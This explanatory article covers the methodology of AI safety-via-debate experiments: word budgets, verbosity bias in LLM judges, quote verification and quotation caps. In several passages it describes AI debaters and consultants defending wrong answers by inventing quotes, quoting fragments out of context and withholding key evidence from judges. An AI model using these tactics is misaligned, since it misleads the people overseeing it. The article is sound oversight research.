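# Controlling for length and presentation in AI debate experiments: limits set in advance and statistical adjustment afterwards

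## Debate experiments and the problem of length

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions their supervisors cannot answer unaided. Two systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than either picks one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) presents it as a training method. Developers already train AI systems on human judgments of their output, but a judge who cannot tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one will reward both.

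The basic game is zero-sum. Both agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge decides who gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical matter. In their example, two agents debate where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge reads only this single line of objection and reply, not a survey of all destinations. On this view, long arguments are usually long because they branch into many sub-arguments, and a capable opponent can go straight to the branch that fails. Brevity was therefore part of the design from the start, long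 before researchers worried about judges who prefer long answers.

To test debate without AI systems that surpass people, Irving and colleagues suggested using debaters that know more than the judge instead of debaters that think better. The debaters get a source that the judge cannot see, and the experiment limits how much of it they can convey. In their small trial, two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, and the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. When two debaters committed to different labels and chose the six pixels between them, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The pixel limit creates the problem that debate is meant to solve, because a judge that saw the whole image would not need debaters.

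### Stories the judge has not read

The best-known debate experiments with text share a design and take their questions from *QuALITY* (2021), a multiple-choice dataset by Pang, Parrish and colleagues. Its articles and stories average 5,159 tokens (words or pieces of words). Writers read a whole text and composed questions with four answer options. One group of annotators then answered with no time limit, while another had 45 seconds per question to skim or search the text. The HARD subset consists of the questions that most of the timed annotators got wrong, about half of the total. The untimed annotators also picked the best "distractor", the most tempting wrong option.

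In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) turned these questions into debates between people, many of them from a university debating team. One debater defended the correct answer and the other the best distractor. Both could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted, a set-up called information asymmetry. The stories were science fiction, mostly decades old, so general knowledge was of little use. In 91% of debates, the judge began with a credence between 45% and 55%.

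Information asymmetry is a limited stand-in for a gap in ability. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, point out that future systems will probably exceed people in reasoning and creativity as well as in access to documents. They tested debate on nine tasks, with large language models (LLMs) as debaters and judges. Debate generally beat a judge answering alone when the debaters had an article the judge could not see, but results were mixed on the other tasks. With information asymmetry, a longer argument can deserve to win, because each extra sentence may carry a fact from the hidden text that the judge has no other way to learn.

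The usual baseline is consultancy, which Michael and colleagues devised. A single expert argues for one of two answers, and the judge questions the expert before deciding. The consultant's answer is chosen at random, so it is correct half the time. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback. This common method trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, so the model may learn to sound right whether or not it is. Their judges reached 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with consultancy.

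Kenton and colleagues also found that debate did better than consultancy on every task, but they call consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant must defend a false answer in half of the sessions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a baseline without this requirement, in which the judge sees an answer proposed by a stronger model. The debate condition adds a critic.

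Recent debate experiments still use tight length limits. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) told Claude Opus 4.5 debaters to write at most 100 words in each of their three turns, to hold human readers' attention. The debaters had no text hidden from the judges, so their advantage was greater knowledge and skill. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy brought no gain. Debate helped some weaker LLM judges and harmed others.

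### More persuasive, or just longer?

The problem of length became apparent when researchers began to optimise LLM debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran three-round debates on QuALITY stories, with both debaters writing at the same time in each round. They measured judge accuracy, the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer, in matches between two copies of the same model. They also measured win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks a particular debater's answer, correct or not. Researchers can compute a win rate without knowing the correct answers, so it is the natural measure to optimise when no answer key exists.

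They also used win rates to estimate Elo ratings, the kind used in chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the predicted probability that the first wins is 1/(1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)). A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of debates.

One method Khan and colleagues used to produce stronger debaters was critique-and-refinement. The debater drafts an argument, and a critic model, which also has the story, writes several critiques of it. A preference model picks the most helpful critique, and the debater uses it to rewrite the argument. In early trials, the rewritten arguments had a higher win rate than the baseline, but they were also often much longer. The researchers could not tell whether the critic had improved the arguments or the judge favored longer ones.

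Khan and colleagues then ran a tournament over 291 questions, instructing debaters to write 100, 200 or 300 words per argument. Ratings from the GPT-4-Turbo judge rose with the word count. The researchers attribute the rise to verbosity bias, a judge's tendency to favour a longer argument more than its content merits, and report that their LLM judges preferred longer arguments even when these were of lower quality.

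That definition requires length to raise an argument's rating "beyond what its content merits", and the tournament alone cannot show this. A debater with 300 words has room for more quotations and replies than one with 100, so some of the rise in rating may be a fair response to better-supported arguments. Khan and colleagues warn that separating the bias from argument quality is difficult. They then imposed strict word limits, under which critique-and-refinement still produced more persuasive debaters than the unaided model, though less persuasive ones than best-of-N (sampling N arguments and keeping the one that a preference model rates most persuasive). The refined arguments still tended towards higher word counts within the permitted range, so the limits reduced the difficulty without quite removing it.

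Presentation can sway human judges too. Michael and colleagues reviewed the human debates that judges had got wrong, and tagged 8% as persuasion by rhetoric and style and 13% as decisions based on superficial behaviour. Neither category isolates length. Khan and colleagues surveyed their human judges, and 56% of respondents said that longer debate arguments were easier to judge. This could mean that longer arguments gave judges more useful information, or that they made judges feel more confident.

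### Three comparisons that length can spoil

Debate experiments make several kinds of comparison, and length enters each of them by a different door.

Debater-against-debater experiments compare win rates to test whether one model, prompt or method persuades better than another. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues have the two debaters swap answers and average the results. Swapping doesn't control for length, because a wordy debater is wordy whichever answer it defends. The critique-and-refinement puzzle is a problem of this kind.

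When both debaters are copies of one model, judge accuracy directly measures whether the debater with the true answer has an advantage. Using copies removes general differences in wordiness between models, but the correct and incorrect sides may still differ in length. A judge who always picks the longer argument without reading either would score 50% if length were unrelated to correctness. If the correct debater writes more in 65% of debates, the judge scores 65%, and the protocol appears to favour truth. If the incorrect debater writes more in 65% of debates, accuracy falls to 35%. Verbosity bias can thus raise or lower judge accuracy, and researchers can't tell which without knowing which side tends to write more.

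In one of the field's more hopeful findings, Khan and colleagues showed that debaters earned higher Elo ratings when defending the correct answer, and that this advantage grew as debaters became more persuasive overall. Kenton and colleagues also found an advantage for the correct side with every debater they tested, but it did not clearly grow in the same way. If skilled debaters wrote more when defending the correct answer, length could explain part of the growing advantage.

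**Debate against consultancy.** A debate has two experts writing instead of one, so under the same limit per argument its transcript can be twice as long as a consultancy's. A judge who does better after a debate may simply have had more to read. Michael and colleagues therefore doubled the consultant's limits, so that the maximum per round was the same under both protocols. Their debates were 68% as long as the consultancies, and debaters revealed slightly less of the story per round (362 characters of new quotation, against 402 for consultants). More text therefore cannot explain why their judges did better with debate.

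Khan and colleagues did not equalise words per round in their early trials with human judges. They then ran an experiment on 16 questions that limited debaters to 150 words per argument and consultants to 300, to rule out longer transcripts as the reason debate won. Debate still outperformed consultancy. In their main test, which kept those limits, human judges were 88% accurate with debate and 78% accurate with consultancy.

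Even so, matching the total word count does not treat debate and consultancy quite equally. The consultant's 300 words all argue for one answer, which is wrong in half of the sessions, while a debate splits the same number of words between two answers. Length can therefore sway a judge in both directions in a debate, but in only one direction in a consultancy. I hesitate to call this a flaw in the comparison, since the researcher wants to test the presence of an opponent, but it means that a judge's susceptibility to length can still matter when word counts match.

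### Confounders and mediators

Two ideas from causal inference help explain what has gone wrong in each case. One is the confounder, a factor that affects both of the things whose connection is being measured. Traffic is slow on days when many people carry umbrellas, because rain brings out the umbrellas and also slows the cars. Anyone who ignores the rain will wrongly conclude that umbrellas slow traffic. In a debate experiment, the model's ability can be a confounder. If a more capable model writes longer arguments and also picks better evidence, longer arguments will win more often even when the judge is indifferent to length.

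A mediator is a factor through which a cause works. Salted crisps make people drink more by making them thirsty, so someone who compared only equally thirsty people might wrongly conclude that crisps have no effect on drinking. Length can be a mediator in a debate. The correct debater may find more supporting passages in the story, write more to present them, and win for that reason. Comparing only arguments of equal length would then remove part of the advantage of being correct.

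Extra words in a debate can include both useful evidence and repetition. A critic's suggestion may lead a debater to add a decisive quotation and forty words of repetition, and a word count does not distinguish between them. Whether a researcher should remove the effect of length therefore depends on what the extra words contain and on which comparison the researcher is making.

### Two remedies

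Researchers can control for length before the judge reads the debate or after the judge decides. Beforehand, they can set limits on words, turns and verified quotes (passages that software has matched to the source text and marked as verbatim for the judge), so that the two sides' arguments are roughly comparable in form. Alternatively, they can let the debaters write as they please, record each argument's length and style along with the verdict, and use regression to estimate what the judge would have decided had those features been equal. This statistical adjustment changes the score that researchers calculate, but not the debate that the judge reads.

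The choice between limits set in advance and statistical adjustment afterwards depends on which leaves less confounding and which is harder to game. Gaming is a concern because experimenters select or train debaters to win. Debaters therefore have an incentive to exploit any feature of presentation that still affects the verdict because the rules don't restrict it or the regression omits it.

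## How word budgets are set and enforced

A word budget limits how much a debater may write, per turn or per debate. People can count their words and trim a draft that is too long, but language models often miss the length a prompt requests. Experimenters who want arguments of similar length therefore also need a rule for drafts that are too long or too short. Khan and colleagues describe such a rule in detail.

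### Requests, filters and cuts

Khan and colleagues told each debater in the prompt not to exceed 100 words per argument, which they described as about the length of a short paragraph and one quotation. They repeated the limit just before the model began to write, because they found the reminder essential for consistent lengths. They also banned closing "In summary" paragraphs as a waste of words. The limit applies only to the argument that the judge reads, not to the planning a debater does in its private scratchpad.

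A request alone controlled length only loosely. When Khan and colleagues plotted the lengths of the arguments, the word counts often centred on the requested number but varied considerably around it. Claude 2.1 sometimes wrote 70 words more than the prompt asked for, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed closer. From these distributions the researchers chose a window: they would ask for 100 words and accept anything between 70 and 150. (One figure caption has 60 as the lower bound, but the table of settings and the text both have 70.)

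The prompt therefore sets a stricter limit than the filter. A debater that writes 145 words breaks its instructions but still passes. This keeps drafts that would otherwise be discarded, but it also lets a model that follows instructions loosely write up to 50% more words than one that stops at 100.

Khan and colleagues enforced the window of 70 to 150 words by rejection sampling, which means generating extra drafts and discarding those that fail a test. For a debater using best-of-16, a preference model picks the most persuasive of 16 arguments. The program generates 48 drafts, three for each argument it needs, and checks that each contains a properly marked argument of the right length. If enough drafts pass, the preference model chooses only among valid arguments. With two such debaters and three rounds, the program generates 288 drafts per debate.

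If too few pass, the program makes up the number with drafts that failed. It first cuts any overlong draft to the word limit. When the cut falls inside a quotation, the program closes the quotation there, so that the quote checker can still verify what remains. It then adds an ellipsis and a label marking the argument as truncated. (The printed pseudo-code computes the truncated drafts and then appends the untruncated originals. This looks like a slip, since the accompanying text describes the truncation clearly.)

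Cutting can't fix a draft that is too short, so the procedure as described can still let a 50-word argument into the pool when valid drafts run out. How often the program uses failed drafts depends on how many arguments the debater needs. Suppose each draft independently has a 50% chance of passing. A debater that needs one argument gets three drafts, and all three fail one time in eight. A best-of-16 debater gets 48 drafts, and fewer than 16 pass less than 1% of the time. Even then, the preference model can select a valid one.

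The even chance is only an illustration, and Khan and colleagues chose three candidates because that number worked best in practice. But the asymmetry holds for any pass rate well above a third. A plain model will submit arguments that are cut off or too short more often than a heavily optimised one, which makes optimisation look slightly more effective than it is when the two debate each other.

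Khan and colleagues set a separate budget for critique-and-refinement, limiting the critic to 150 words and two bullet points when it advised a debater, and to double that when it advised a consultant. When the critic gave five bullet points in tests, debaters tried to act on all of them and no longer kept to their own word limit.

For consultants, the researchers doubled the debaters' target and limits, asking for 200 words per argument and accepting 140 to 300. Over three rounds, the experts in either protocol can therefore write between 420 and 900 words in total, or 600 if every argument hits its target. The doubling gives both protocols the same total word budget, while the accepted range limits how much two debaters in the same debate can differ in length.

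The 900-word budget covers only what the experts write. A consultancy also contains the judge's questions, which GPT-4-Turbo wrote when people judged a finished transcript. The equivalent debates contain no questions, so a consultancy transcript can still be slightly longer.

### What the tournament can justify

The case for a limit rests mainly on a tournament in which Khan and colleagues varied argument length. Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo each entered as three players, told to write 100, 200 or 300 words respectively. The tournament used the Swiss system, which pairs players with similar records in each round, so not everyone has to meet. Elo ratings rose with word count, and the researchers call the rise notable but show its size only in a chart.

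This tournament did not enforce the requested lengths. A Claude argument with a 100-word target could run to 170 words, nearly as long as one with a 200-word target. Such overlap would shrink the measured effect of length rather than create one. GPT-4-Turbo also judged debates in which it was a debater, and LLM judges sometimes favour their own output. That might raise the ratings it received as a debater at all three lengths, but it wouldn't explain why longer arguments were rated higher.

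The Swiss system makes some comparisons indirect. Khan and colleagues' rule for the number of rounds gives three rounds for six players, or nine matches out of fifteen possible pairings. If the 100-word and 300-word versions of a model never met, their relative ratings depend on how each performed against other opponents.

Even so, the tournament supports Khan and colleagues' advice that other researchers filter strictly or truncate. They wanted to compare prompts and methods by win rate, and the tournament showed that an instruction to write more can raise the win rate by itself.

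The tournament gives no reason to prefer a target of 100 words to one of 200 or 300. Elo ratings measure how often a judge picks a debater's answer, so they cannot show whether judges find the truth more often in short debates or in long ones. A target of 300 words for everyone would also have been fair to the debaters. Khan and colleagues based the 70–150 word window on how closely their models could hit a target, and did not test which length works best for the judge.

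Within the window, one argument can be slightly more than twice as long as another, about the same ratio as between the tournament's 200-word and 100-word targets. Over three rounds, one debater could write 450 words against an opponent's 210. Most pairs of arguments were closer in length than that. GPT-4-Turbo kept near the 100-word target, while other models varied more within the window. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo will therefore write arguments of similar length. When different models debate, or a plain debater faces one that refines its arguments, the lengths can still differ, and the judge may reward the difference.

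### Short and long arguments before human judges

The tournament used an LLM judge, but Khan and colleagues also tested argument length with human judges in small experiments before their main study. The first four, in November 2023, enforced no word limits. In a survey after the fourth, most respondents found longer arguments easier to judge. Experiment 5 then compared two enforced ranges, 80–110 and 300–350 words per argument, using 578 judgements on 32 questions.

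Both ranges are tighter than the later 70–150 window. The longest permitted argument is 38% longer than the shortest in the short condition and 17% longer in the long one, compared with 114% in the later window. Models of that time could evidently be held to tighter limits, though this presumably meant discarding more drafts.

In Khan and colleagues' static debates, where human judges read a finished transcript and asked no questions, accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% across experiments. Debate beat consultancy in every experiment that ran both. The static debates included experiments with no word limit and experiments with a 150-word cap, so the accuracy range gives no sign that human judges needed long arguments, or that long arguments badly misled them.

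Comparing the experiments can't give a precise estimate of the effect of length, because a difference of a few points could come from other changes between them. People remember stories they have already judged, so each experiment needed new questions, and some sets may have been harder than others. Khan and colleagues also changed the prompts, preference models and degree of optimisation between experiments.

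The comparison within Experiment 5 avoids that problem because Khan and colleagues rotated questions among the conditions of each experiment, but it rests on few judgements. If the 578 judgements were split evenly across debate and consultancy at two lengths, each combination received about 145. With accuracy near 89%, accuracy on short and long debates could then differ by about seven points by chance alone. The true uncertainty is greater because each question was judged several times.

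Experiment 5 and the tournament also measure different things. In the tournament, a debater with a 100-word target could face one with a 300-word target, and the judge could favour the longer argument. In Experiment 5, both debaters wrote within the same range, so its results help show whether people judge long debates more accurately than short ones, but not whether they favour the longer of two arguments in the same debate. None of the human experiments that Khan and colleagues list pairs arguments of unequal length in this way, so their evidence of verbosity bias comes from an LLM judge, and the cap is a sensible precaution for human judges.

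Experiment 6, which set equal limits per round for both protocols, followed a week later. Debate kept its lead, but the experiment was small, with 318 judgements on 16 questions. Khan and colleagues also introduced a new prompt for debaters and combined best-of-4 with critique-and-refinement. The new prompt may have made up for some of what debaters lost when consultants received twice their allowance.

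Experiment 6 therefore shows that debate can win without extra text, but not how much of its earlier lead came from extra text. The main study is better evidence that debate can win under equal conditions, because it kept the same caps, used 47 questions and applied best-of-16 to both debaters and consultants.

### Equal allowances, unequal use

Michael and colleagues measured their budgets in characters. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, roughly 130 words, and a consultant could write up to 1,500, as much as two debaters together. Judges' comments were limited to 750 characters. Part of each allowance could be used for quotations, which had their own smaller limit.

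Michael and colleagues set no minimum length, and the experts used different shares of their allowances. The researchers ran both protocols with human experts and again with GPT-4 as the expert, and recorded how much the experts wrote per round on average.

| Experts | Debate, characters per round (of 1,500) | Consultancy, characters per round (of 1,500) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,319 (88%) | 1,004 (67%) |
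| GPT-4 | 1,188 (79%) | 926 (62%) |

Human debaters together wrote 31% more per round than a human consultant with the same total allowance. The gap was nearly the same for GPT-4, at 28%, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of the people who took part. A plausible reason, which Michael and colleagues did not test, is that each debater has to make a case and answer an opponent, while a consultant only has to answer the judge's latest question.

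Most of the additional text in human debates was argument. Human consultants quoted slightly more of the story per round than debaters did. Excluding quotations, debate judges read about 950 characters per round and consultancy judges about 600, a difference of nearly 60% even though the two protocols had the same nominal budgets.

The difference per round also affects how to read the finding that human debates were 68% as long as consultancies. That figure matches the ratio of average rounds, 2.7 to 4.0. Multiplying average rounds by average characters per round gives about 3,600 characters of expert text for a typical debate and 4,000 for a typical consultancy, so the debate is about 89% as long. This estimate is approximate because longer sessions may have had shorter turns.

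Khan and colleagues addressed unequal use of the word budget by adding a minimum. Consultants must write at least 140 words, and debaters must write at least 70 unless valid drafts run out. The drawback is that an expert with nothing more to say must keep writing, and the judge must read the extra text. A 70-word minimum probably forces little padding, but raising it to 130 to make arguments nearly equal in length might give the judge more repetition to read.

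These results also suggest that experimenters should report how many words their debaters and consultants wrote, alongside the limit. A reader who knew only that both protocols allowed 1,500 characters could not discover the 31% gap. The same applies to the correct and incorrect sides of a debate, which may write different amounts under the same limit.

### Limits in later experiments

Kenton and colleagues, who adapted their prompts from Khan and colleagues, asked both debaters and consultants for at most 150 words per turn, hoping to limit verbosity bias. Over the default three rounds, two debaters can write 900 words in total and a consultant 450. They found that debate beat consultancy on every task, but the debates in that comparison could contain twice as much expert text.

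The imbalance may have mattered little. Cutting both protocols from three turns to one, which removes two thirds of the text, had no significant effect on judge accuracy in their tests, so a shortage of words is unlikely to have held consultancy back. A one-turn debate has at most 300 words of expert text, less than a three-turn consultancy. The imbalance is most concerning on tasks with a hidden article, where a consultant with more words could pass on more of the article.

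Kenton and colleagues put their limit in the prompt, so its effect depends on how closely the model follows instructions. The distributions that Khan and colleagues plotted show how far a model could depart from a requested length in late 2023. Newer models may follow such requests more closely, in which case researchers could use a narrower window and would need to fall back on truncated drafts less often.

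Experimenters have also used word budgets for reasons other than equalising length. Carro and colleagues set their 100-word limit to hold readers' attention, which requires only an upper limit. Equalising length also requires a lower limit, so an experimenter who borrows a limit chosen for readability should still check how much each side wrote.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* lists verbosity bias among the failings of LLM judges that matter for debate transcripts. Its protocols fix the number of speeches. Two rounds follow the proposer's answer, each with two speeches in a debate and one in a consultancy. The study excluded questions on which the models repeatedly exceeded their provider's output limit, which made up less than 5% of any dataset. That limit also restricts length, but it exists for engineering reasons and does not make two arguments equal in length.

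The study provides indirect evidence about length. Removing the rebuttals did not measurably change the judge's performance, and a single critique provided most of the benefit of debate. But the judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer, so further speeches could not reveal any hidden text. Extra words might help more in a debate about a QuALITY story that the judge can't read.

The main evidence on length control is old for this field. Khan and colleagues ran their experiments between November 2023 and January 2024 with models such as GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, and Michael and colleagues used an earlier version of GPT-4. The 2026 experiments use far stronger models, but Carro and colleagues used a single word limit, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* varied the number of speeches. Neither study tested the same debaters at several lengths with one judge,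 so neither shows whether a current LLM judge still prefers longer arguments, as GPT-4-Turbo did. The 70–150 word window reflects how accurately two 2023 models could hit a 100-word target, so a researcher using newer debaters would need to plot those debaters' word counts before adopting it.

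## How quotes are verified and limited

A word budget does not stop a debater from making up quotes. When the judge cannot see the story, a 120-word argument with invented quotes can look as well supported as one of the same length with real quotes. Khan and colleagues warn that without a check, a debater assigned the wrong answer could invent a narrative in which that answer is right, and the judge could not find out. They therefore use a tool that compares each quote with the story and marks the result for the judge. Michael and colleagues also capped how much of the story a debater could quote.

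### Matching a quote to the story

In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the prompt tells each debater to put quotations inside quote tags. Once the debater has written an argument, a program strips the punctuation from each tagged passage and the full story, converts both to lower case, and searches the story for the passage as an unbroken string. It marks the passage as verified if it finds a match and unverified if it doesn't. The program ignores any quotation without tags, even one in ordinary quotation marks, so that quotation reaches the judge without either label. Human judges saw verified quotes highlighted in green and unverified ones in yellow.

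*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes the same kind of tagging in experiments that trained debaters with reinforcement learning. A quote with a benign copying error received the same unverified mark as a fabricated one, so the mark is only weak evidence of dishonesty.

Even a careful quote can fail Khan and colleagues' matching rule if the debater shortens a long sentence with an ellipsis. The program strips the dots and then finds no match, because the words on either side of the gap are not adjacent in the story. The debater would have to tag the two halves separately.

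Stripping punctuation can also allow the program to verify a quotation that changes the meaning. If a character asks "He was guilty?", a debater can quote the words as a statement and the program will verify them. Khan and colleagues also do not mention a minimum quotation length, and a fragment of two common words would appear in almost any story.

The marks affect the debate before the judge reads it. From the next round on, each debater sees which of the opponent's quotes passed. Debaters also read in the prompt that repeating a quote brings no advantage and that they should point out when an opponent offers no quotes. For a best-of-N debater, the program checks the quotes in every draft before the preference model rates it, so a draft can lose because of failed quotes. In critique-and-refinement, the critic is meant to catch inexact or untagged quotes, although Khan and colleagues list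 the critic's own misquotations as something still to improve.

Checking drafts before selection may help explain why debaters with either kind of optimisation used more verified quotes than plain versions of the same model. GPT-4-Turbo's quotes were mostly verified, while Claude models quoted more often but in shorter pieces. Khan and colleagues think accurate quoting is probably one reason GPT-4-Turbo persuaded the judge more often than Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo did. That is plausible, but a more capable model presumably argues better in other ways too, so the correlation cannot show how much the quotes contributed.

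Khan and colleagues used a separate measure to count invented quotes. They called a quote fake if it was more than seven words long and shared no short runs of words with the story. This excludes near misses, which the judge sees marked as unverified, just like invented quotes. GPT-4-Turbo produced fewer fake quotes than Claude or GPT-3.5-Turbo.

### Whether the judge uses the marks

Verification protects the judge only if the judge gives more weight to verified quotes than to unverified ones. Khan and colleagues found that their first prompts for the LLM judge did not make it do this. They tested the prompts on 150 questions by editing finished transcripts, either removing one debater's quote tags or relabelling that debater's verified quotes as unverified. The quoted words stayed the same, so the test isolated the effect of the tags and labels.

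A judge that uses the verification marks should do well when the incorrect debater's quotes are labelled unverified, and badly when the correct debater's are. Under the first prompts, accuracy was about the same in every version because the judge believed unverified quotes as much as verified ones. Khan and colleagues then explained the quote system more explicitly and added advice for the judge's reasoning before it answers. With the new prompt, accuracy was high when they relabelled the incorrect debater's quotes and low when they relabelled the correct debater's.

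The contrast is convincing evidence that the wording of the judge's prompt matters. It is weaker evidence of how well the improved judge resists real fabrications, because every relabelled quote was genuine. A debater who invents a passage can make it fit the assigned answer exactly, which may persuade the judge more than a real passage with the wrong label. Khan and colleagues also report that their LLM judges sometimes believed unverified quotes after being told not to trust them. The test also cannot rule out a small effect of the marks under the first prompts, because at 75% accuracy, for example, a sample of 150 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

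Kenton and colleagues adapted the judge's instructions for their own tasks with a hidden article. They told the judge that verified quotes match the article directly and that unverified quotes, including any passage in plain quotation marks, should not be trusted. A judge that follows this instruction will not trust quotations that the software never checked.

A strict judge can also penalise an honest debater who copies a sentence badly. Khan and colleagues looked for this in the verdicts their human judges got wrong, and found that the honest expert's use of unverified quotes contributed to 3% of the errors in consultancy and none in debate. Their experts were GPT-4-Turbo models, which quoted accurately. If a debater copied less carefully, strict judging could lead to more wrong verdicts.

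In Khan and colleagues' survey of human judges, 13 of the 16 respondents (81%) said they relied mostly on quotes when deciding. These are self-reports, and the question did not distinguish verified quotes from unverified ones. Khan and colleagues ran the relabelling test only on LLM judges, so it is unknown how much people discount a quote highlighted in yellow.

### Limiting how much a debater can quote

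A debater who can prove that a passage is genuine has a reason to quote a great deal, and at the extreme could quote the whole story. The judge would then be answering a reading comprehension question. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, LLM judges reached 75.6% accuracy with debate, while judges with the full text reached 92.5%. Unlimited quotation could raise the first figure towards the second, and researchers might credit debate with an improvement that came from the judge reading the story.

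Michael and colleagues limited each debater's turn to 750 characters, of which at most 250 (roughly 40 words) could be certified quotation. Two debaters could quote 500 characters per round between them, and a consultant could quote 500 alone. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, so the debaters or the consultant could quote at most about 1.8% of an average story in each round. The interface highlighted certified quotes in yellow, the colour that Khan and colleagues used for unverified ones.

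Michael and colleagues say they penalize the judge slightly for each extra round because debaters could reveal the entire story if a debate continued indefinitely. The same risk is a good reason to cap quotation. At 500 characters per round, revealing an average story would take 56 rounds.

The general length limit would have restricted quotation even without a separate cap, though less tightly. Two debaters who wrote nothing but quotes could together have revealed 1,500 characters per round, or 5.4% of an average story, and the whole story in 19 rounds. Khan and colleagues describe no separate quotation limit. Their 900-word cap per transcript would let debaters quote perhaps a sixth of a typical story if they used every word for quotes.

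Radhakrishnan reports that the Anthropic experiments did not limit how much debaters could quote, and that the amount stayed roughly constant over training. If it had risen dramatically, or if a debater had tried to quote the whole passage, the researchers would have penalised the behaviour or tightened the rules. Intervening only when needed is a reasonable alternative to a fixed cap if someone is monitoring the transcripts. But different training or a different judge might reward longer quotation, and a cap prevents the problem even if nobody is watching for it.

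Michael and colleagues also recorded how much of their quotation allowance the experts used. The middle column below counts only material new to the session, and the last column gives the share of quoted material that repeated earlier quotes.

| Experts and protocol | New quotation per round (of 500 characters) | Share of quotation repeated |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 362 | 3% |
| People, consultancy | 402 | 2% |
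| GPT-4, debate | 127 | 35% |
| GPT-4, consultancy | 169 | 26% |

The GPT-4 experts left most of their allowance unused and used part of the rest to repeat quotes. Judges often complained that asking GPT-4 for new quotes did not reliably produce them. A larger allowance would probably not have helped those sessions much. The cap mattered more for human experts, whose average of 362 or 402 characters out of 500 suggests that some turns reached the limit.

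Over a whole session, human debates revealed on average 3.5% of the story (about 1,000 characters) and human consultancies 5.8% (about 1,600). Judges of human debates were right more often than consultancy judges, even though they saw less verified text. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges have little reason to trust a consultant's claims, so consultants have to rely on evidence. In a debate, a claim becomes more credible if the opponent fails to refute it, even without a quotation.

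### Quotes without arguments

Khan and colleagues tested the value of quotes separately from that of argument by running debates and consultancies in three versions. Experts could present only quotes in the first, write only arguments without quotes in the second, and use both in the third, which was the usual format. GPT-4-Turbo served as the judge and, with best-of-16 selection, as the expert.

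Judges were most accurate when they saw only quotes, less accurate with both quotes and arguments, and least accurate with only arguments. Khan and colleagues say accuracy was low with only arguments because experts defending the incorrect answer can lie more easily. They describe accuracy with only quotes as much higher than in the usual format, and conclude that free argument helps the incorrect side persuade the judge.

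The LLM judge did better when debates contained only quotes, which leave almost no room for confident phrasing or a neat summary. Khan and colleagues nevertheless kept both quotes and arguments, because human judges find that format more natural to read and because it is closer to how people use LLMs. They did not test quotes alone on human judges, who might struggle to see how a quote relates to the question without an accompanying argument.

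The advantage of quotes alone may have another cause. If the three versions had similar length limits, an expert who could write no argument had more room for extracts, and the judge may have seen more of the story. The result could then reflect both less rhetoric and more evidence. Khan and colleagues do not say in their account of the test how much text was quoted in each version. An experimenter could separate the two effects by giving each version the same quotation allowance, as Michael and colleagues did for their two protocols.

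The advantage may also depend on how well the incorrect side chooses its quotes. In Michael and colleagues' study, human consultants defending the wrong answer deceived their judges in 40% of sessions, compared with only 13% for GPT-4 consultants. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 selection is a stronger opponent than the plain GPT-4 in that study, but it may still have been worse than a practised human debater at finding genuine passages that mislead. A quotes-only format could be less safe with more skilled debaters than it was here.

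The finding also bears on whether a quotation cap is neutral between the two sides. If quotes mainly help the correct debater, a tight cap hurts that debater more than the opponent, even though both have the same allowance. Michael and colleagues did not vary their cap, so no one can tell from their results whether 250 characters was too strict or too generous.

### What a match does not establish

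A verified mark shows only that the quoted text appears in the story. The judge can't tell from it who speaks the words, whether the speaker is lying, or what happens on the next page. If the story contains the sentence "I never believed that he was guilty," a debater can quote "he was guilty" and the program will verify it.

The judge needs some context to see that the quote is misleading, but including context uses up the quotation limit. The misleading fragment takes only 13 characters, while the sentence that corrects it takes 36. In a debate, the opponent can quote the missing words from a separate allowance, but a consultant who wants to mislead the judge has no opponent to do this. Michael and colleagues' interface helps a little by listing all the quotes in the order they appear in the story, so a judge can see that one passage comes before another but can't see the text between them.

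String matching also cannot show whether a quotation is relevant, because a quotation can be accurate and complete yet lend no support to the claim beside it. Ought (2020), a research organisation, had people judge this support directly. Participants assessed arguments one step at a time instead of reading a whole debate. For each step, they estimated how likely a claim was to be true given the smaller claims or quotes offered in support. This still requires human judgement, but it separates the question of whether a quote supports a claim from the question of whether the quote is genuine.

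The most serious limitation is that a set of verified quotes can leave out the passage that decides the question. Michael and colleagues reviewed the human consultancies in which the judge chose wrongly, about 25 of 96, and tagged the causes, allowing several per session. In 52% of these sessions, or roughly 13, the judge had not managed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. No other cause was nearly as common in consultancy, though the sample is small and the tags are the researchers' own judgements.

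Khan and colleagues found the same problem with LLM consultants, in a larger set of errors. They tagged 74% of wrong verdicts in consultancy as failures to extract key evidence. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer often quoted passages that plausibly supported it and avoided those that would have disproved it. Judges asked for contrary evidence but usually didn't get it. No quote checker can solve this problem, because an honest consultant with no contrary passage to show looks the same as a dishonest one hiding it. Whether or not debaters could learn to omit evidence as a deliberate strategy, the omissions already caused errors in experiments where the quote tool worked as intended.

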